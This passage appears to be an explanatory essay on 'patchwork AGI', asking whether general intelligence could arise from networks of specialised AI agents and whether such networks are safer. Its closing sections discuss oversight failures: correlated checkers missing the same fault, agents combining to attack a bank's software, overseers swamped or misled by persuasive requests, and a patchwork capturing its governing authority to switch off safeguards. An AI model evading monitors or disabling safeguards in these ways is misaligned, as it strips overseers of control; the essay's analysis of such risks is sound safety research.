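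Markets can work with less capable members. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated markets in which the traders were programs that made random offers but couldn't buy or sell at a loss. The markets still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The market's rules supplied a competence that the traders lacked, but only one, and a market like this couldn't diagnose an illness. A fairer test of the analogy would be to replace everyone in a firm with programs that could do only their listed duties, and then see whether the firm could make something new.

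### Is general intelligence one thing?

The argument so far has treated general intelligence as something a system or a collection either has or lacks. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, questioned this in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He pointed out that people are good at many problems, but mainly those presented in a form that suits human learning. We would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated program chosen at random will do. Psychologists find that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but Armstrong took this to show only that abilities are correlated in humans, which might not be true of machines. He thought that organisations, and people with computers, are closer to being general than individuals are, though they have blind spots of their own.

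He illustrated the point with an imaginary world in which there are three kinds of intelligence, each scored up to 100, and a system's power is the product of its scores. Suppose the first three systems in this table take equal effort to build:

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
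| Social specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, badly combined | 21 | 21 | 5 | 2,205 |
| The same two, perfectly combined | 100 | 100 | 5 | 50,000 |

The generalist is the worst choice here, but the last two rows matter more for a collection. The bad combination, whose scores are Armstrong's, is less powerful than the social specialist alone. If each specialist kept its full strength in its own field, the pair would be 20 times as powerful as either. The numbers are invented, so they can't show which case is more realistic, but they do show that we can't tell much about a collection's power from how good its specialists are until we know how well they combine.

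In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a reader pointed out that mathematicians know very good ways to combine predictors, such as giving less weight to those that have often been wrong. That works when all the predictors answer the same question. It is harder to see how to combine a program that understands people with one that predicts share prices. Another example was Columbus, who had to divide his time between charming royalty for money, inspecting ships and testing the crew. An expert in each could advise him, but he had to decide how much an extra day at court was worth compared with an extra day at the docks.

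Wei Dai, another participant, argued from evolution that generalists are worth building. People can specialise in thousands of fields that evolution never prepared them for, such as programming and chemical engineering, which suggests that training a general learner is an effective way to get a specialist. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide. He cited the history of AI instead, saying that researchers had made great progress in narrow fields since 1956 but very little in general intelligence. That was a fair summary in 2014, but it is now out of date.

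### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general. An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools. They call general intelligence of this kind "patchwork AGI".

In their account, an agent that receives a task passes it to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If none is good enough, the agents split the task up, restate it or work on it together. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol help agents find each other's skills. There may be a central orchestrator, but agents could also borrow or buy skills from one another directly. General abilities might build up slowly as agents join, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

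The reason to expect such a network is economic. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for ways to coordinate them. Tomašev and colleagues add that the network will stay sparse if agents are difficult to connect and deploy. People could also be part of the network. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as delivering a parcel, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

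Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A has agent B find news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D runs code to find trends. Agent A then writes the report. They say that no single agent is capable of financial analysis. But most of the breadth in this example is in A, the controller, which has to determine what a financial report should contain, which agent can supply each part and how the parts fit together. If C mistakes thousands for millions, A also has to detect the error when, for example, a bakery appears to have earned more than a large bank.

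The agents may also be copies of one underlying model with different tools and instructions. An agent can fall short of general intelligence without being narrow, and one built on a language model can discuss almost any subject. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for broad but flawed systems that could make up for each other's weaknesses than for narrow ones like chess programs and calculators.

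One of those weaknesses has since shrunk. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could manage only software tasks that take people less than three hours. METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed about half of tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. As single systems improve, they need less help from a network, although using a network may still be cheaper.

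It would also be hard to tell when a patchwork had become general, because it would have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that none of their members can solve alone. This would require testing the members separately as well as together, since a network with one very capable member could otherwise look like a patchwork.

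### Specialists against general models

Collections of specialised systems will have a lasting advantage only if their members stay ahead in their own fields, and in several fields general models have overtaken them. In May 2023 Google reported that Med-PaLM 2, a language model it had adapted for medicine, scored 86.5% on a standard set of medical exam questions. Six months later, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4, a general model, by changing only how they prompted it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google systems solved four of the six problems, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of six from the ordinary text, within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. This version had extra training in mathematics, so the result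 wasn't a pure test of generality, but it was the same kind of system as the general model.

Chess is the clearest case of specialised systems outperforming general ones. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament between general models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, guessed that its rating was about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Dedicated chess programs are rated above 3,500. Biologists still use specialised programs such as AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, and a specialised program did far better than general models at photo CAPTCHAs. A specialist has an advantage when a field has exact rules that let a program search through possibilities, or when its data look nothing like the text and pictures that general models learn from. It is also usually much cheaper to run.

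A general model can also use specialists, as ChatGPT did in HuggingGPT, but then one part of the collection is general. Many newer specialists, like Med-PaLM 2 and the fine-tuned translation systems, started as general models, so building them includes building a general model.

Drexler argued in 2019 that a single general agent must be harder to build than a collection of specialised services, since it has to contain all their functions, which are no simpler inside a larger system, and also fit them into one autonomous system. He found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. But when engineers trained language models, each a single network, to predict text on almost every subject, the models learned a good deal of translation, programming and medical knowledge without engineers building each function separately. In 2023 Drexler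 accepted that this significantly weakened his argument, though he didn't think it was decisive.

The practical advantage of a collection is that its builders can make it gradually. Each new service is useful by itself, and people can do whatever the services can't do yet. This spreads the cost over many years and customers but doesn't lower the total, because the services that recognise new needs and judge the results still have to become as broadly capable as the people they replace.

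### Would a collection be safer?

A collection might be worth building even if it took more work. Drexler points out that engineers can test each component before connecting it to the rest. A released version doesn't change, so its test results stay valid. Independent systems can also check each other, with one proposing a design and another looking for faults. These checks are much harder to apply to a single agent that keeps changing itself.

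The checks have to be independent, though. Suppose four checkers review a dangerous design, and each misses the fault 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four will miss it one time in 10,000 (0.1⁴). If they are copies of the same model and overlook the same things, all four will miss it one time in ten. Tomašev and colleagues see a benefit in using copies of one model, because the agents' aims are less likely to conflict, but copies are also likely to miss the same faults.

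Their own proposal has four layers of protection, which they say would be robust if the layers fail for largely different reasons:

- **Rules for the market in which agents trade.** Agents would work in an enclosed environment with monitored channels to the outside. Before taking on a risky job, an agent would put down a deposit and lose it if it caused harm. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading when something looked wrong.
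- **Minimum standards for each agent.** It would have to resist attempts to manipulate it, for example, and stop when an authorised person told it to.
- **Monitoring of the whole network.** Human overseers and software would watch for sudden jumps in ability and for groups of agents that work together so closely that they form an "intelligence core".
- **Law and insurance.** These would settle who is liable, charge higher premiums for riskier agents and limit how much power any group of agents could gather.

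Agents that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, so testing each one separately isn't enough. For instance, one agent might find weaknesses in a bank's software while another writes programs to order without knowing what they are for. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) responds to this problem by proposing to add monitoring for emerging general abilities to its framework for governing agents. It also proposes making sure that safety certificates don't put compliant agents at a disadvantage. The paper builds on the patchwork hypothesis but doesn't test it.

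Tomašev and colleagues think that a network may be easier to govern than a single general system, because its members have to exchange messages that overseers can read. This works best when the intelligence is spread across the members. If one agent does most of the thinking, the messages will contain its instructions but few of its reasons, and Soares's objection applies again. People who approve the agents' actions may also receive more requests than they can read, or be misled by a persuasive one.

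Drexler doesn't claim that his services would be safe by default. Criminals could use them, and a collection able to develop any service could also develop the kind of dangerous agent it was meant to make unnecessary. He also warns that services might begin to behave like such an agent through their interactions, and calls for more research on preventing this. Prevention would take a central authority with power over the whole network, but as Tomašev and colleagues point out, a company or the patchwork itself might capture that authority and switch off the safeguards.
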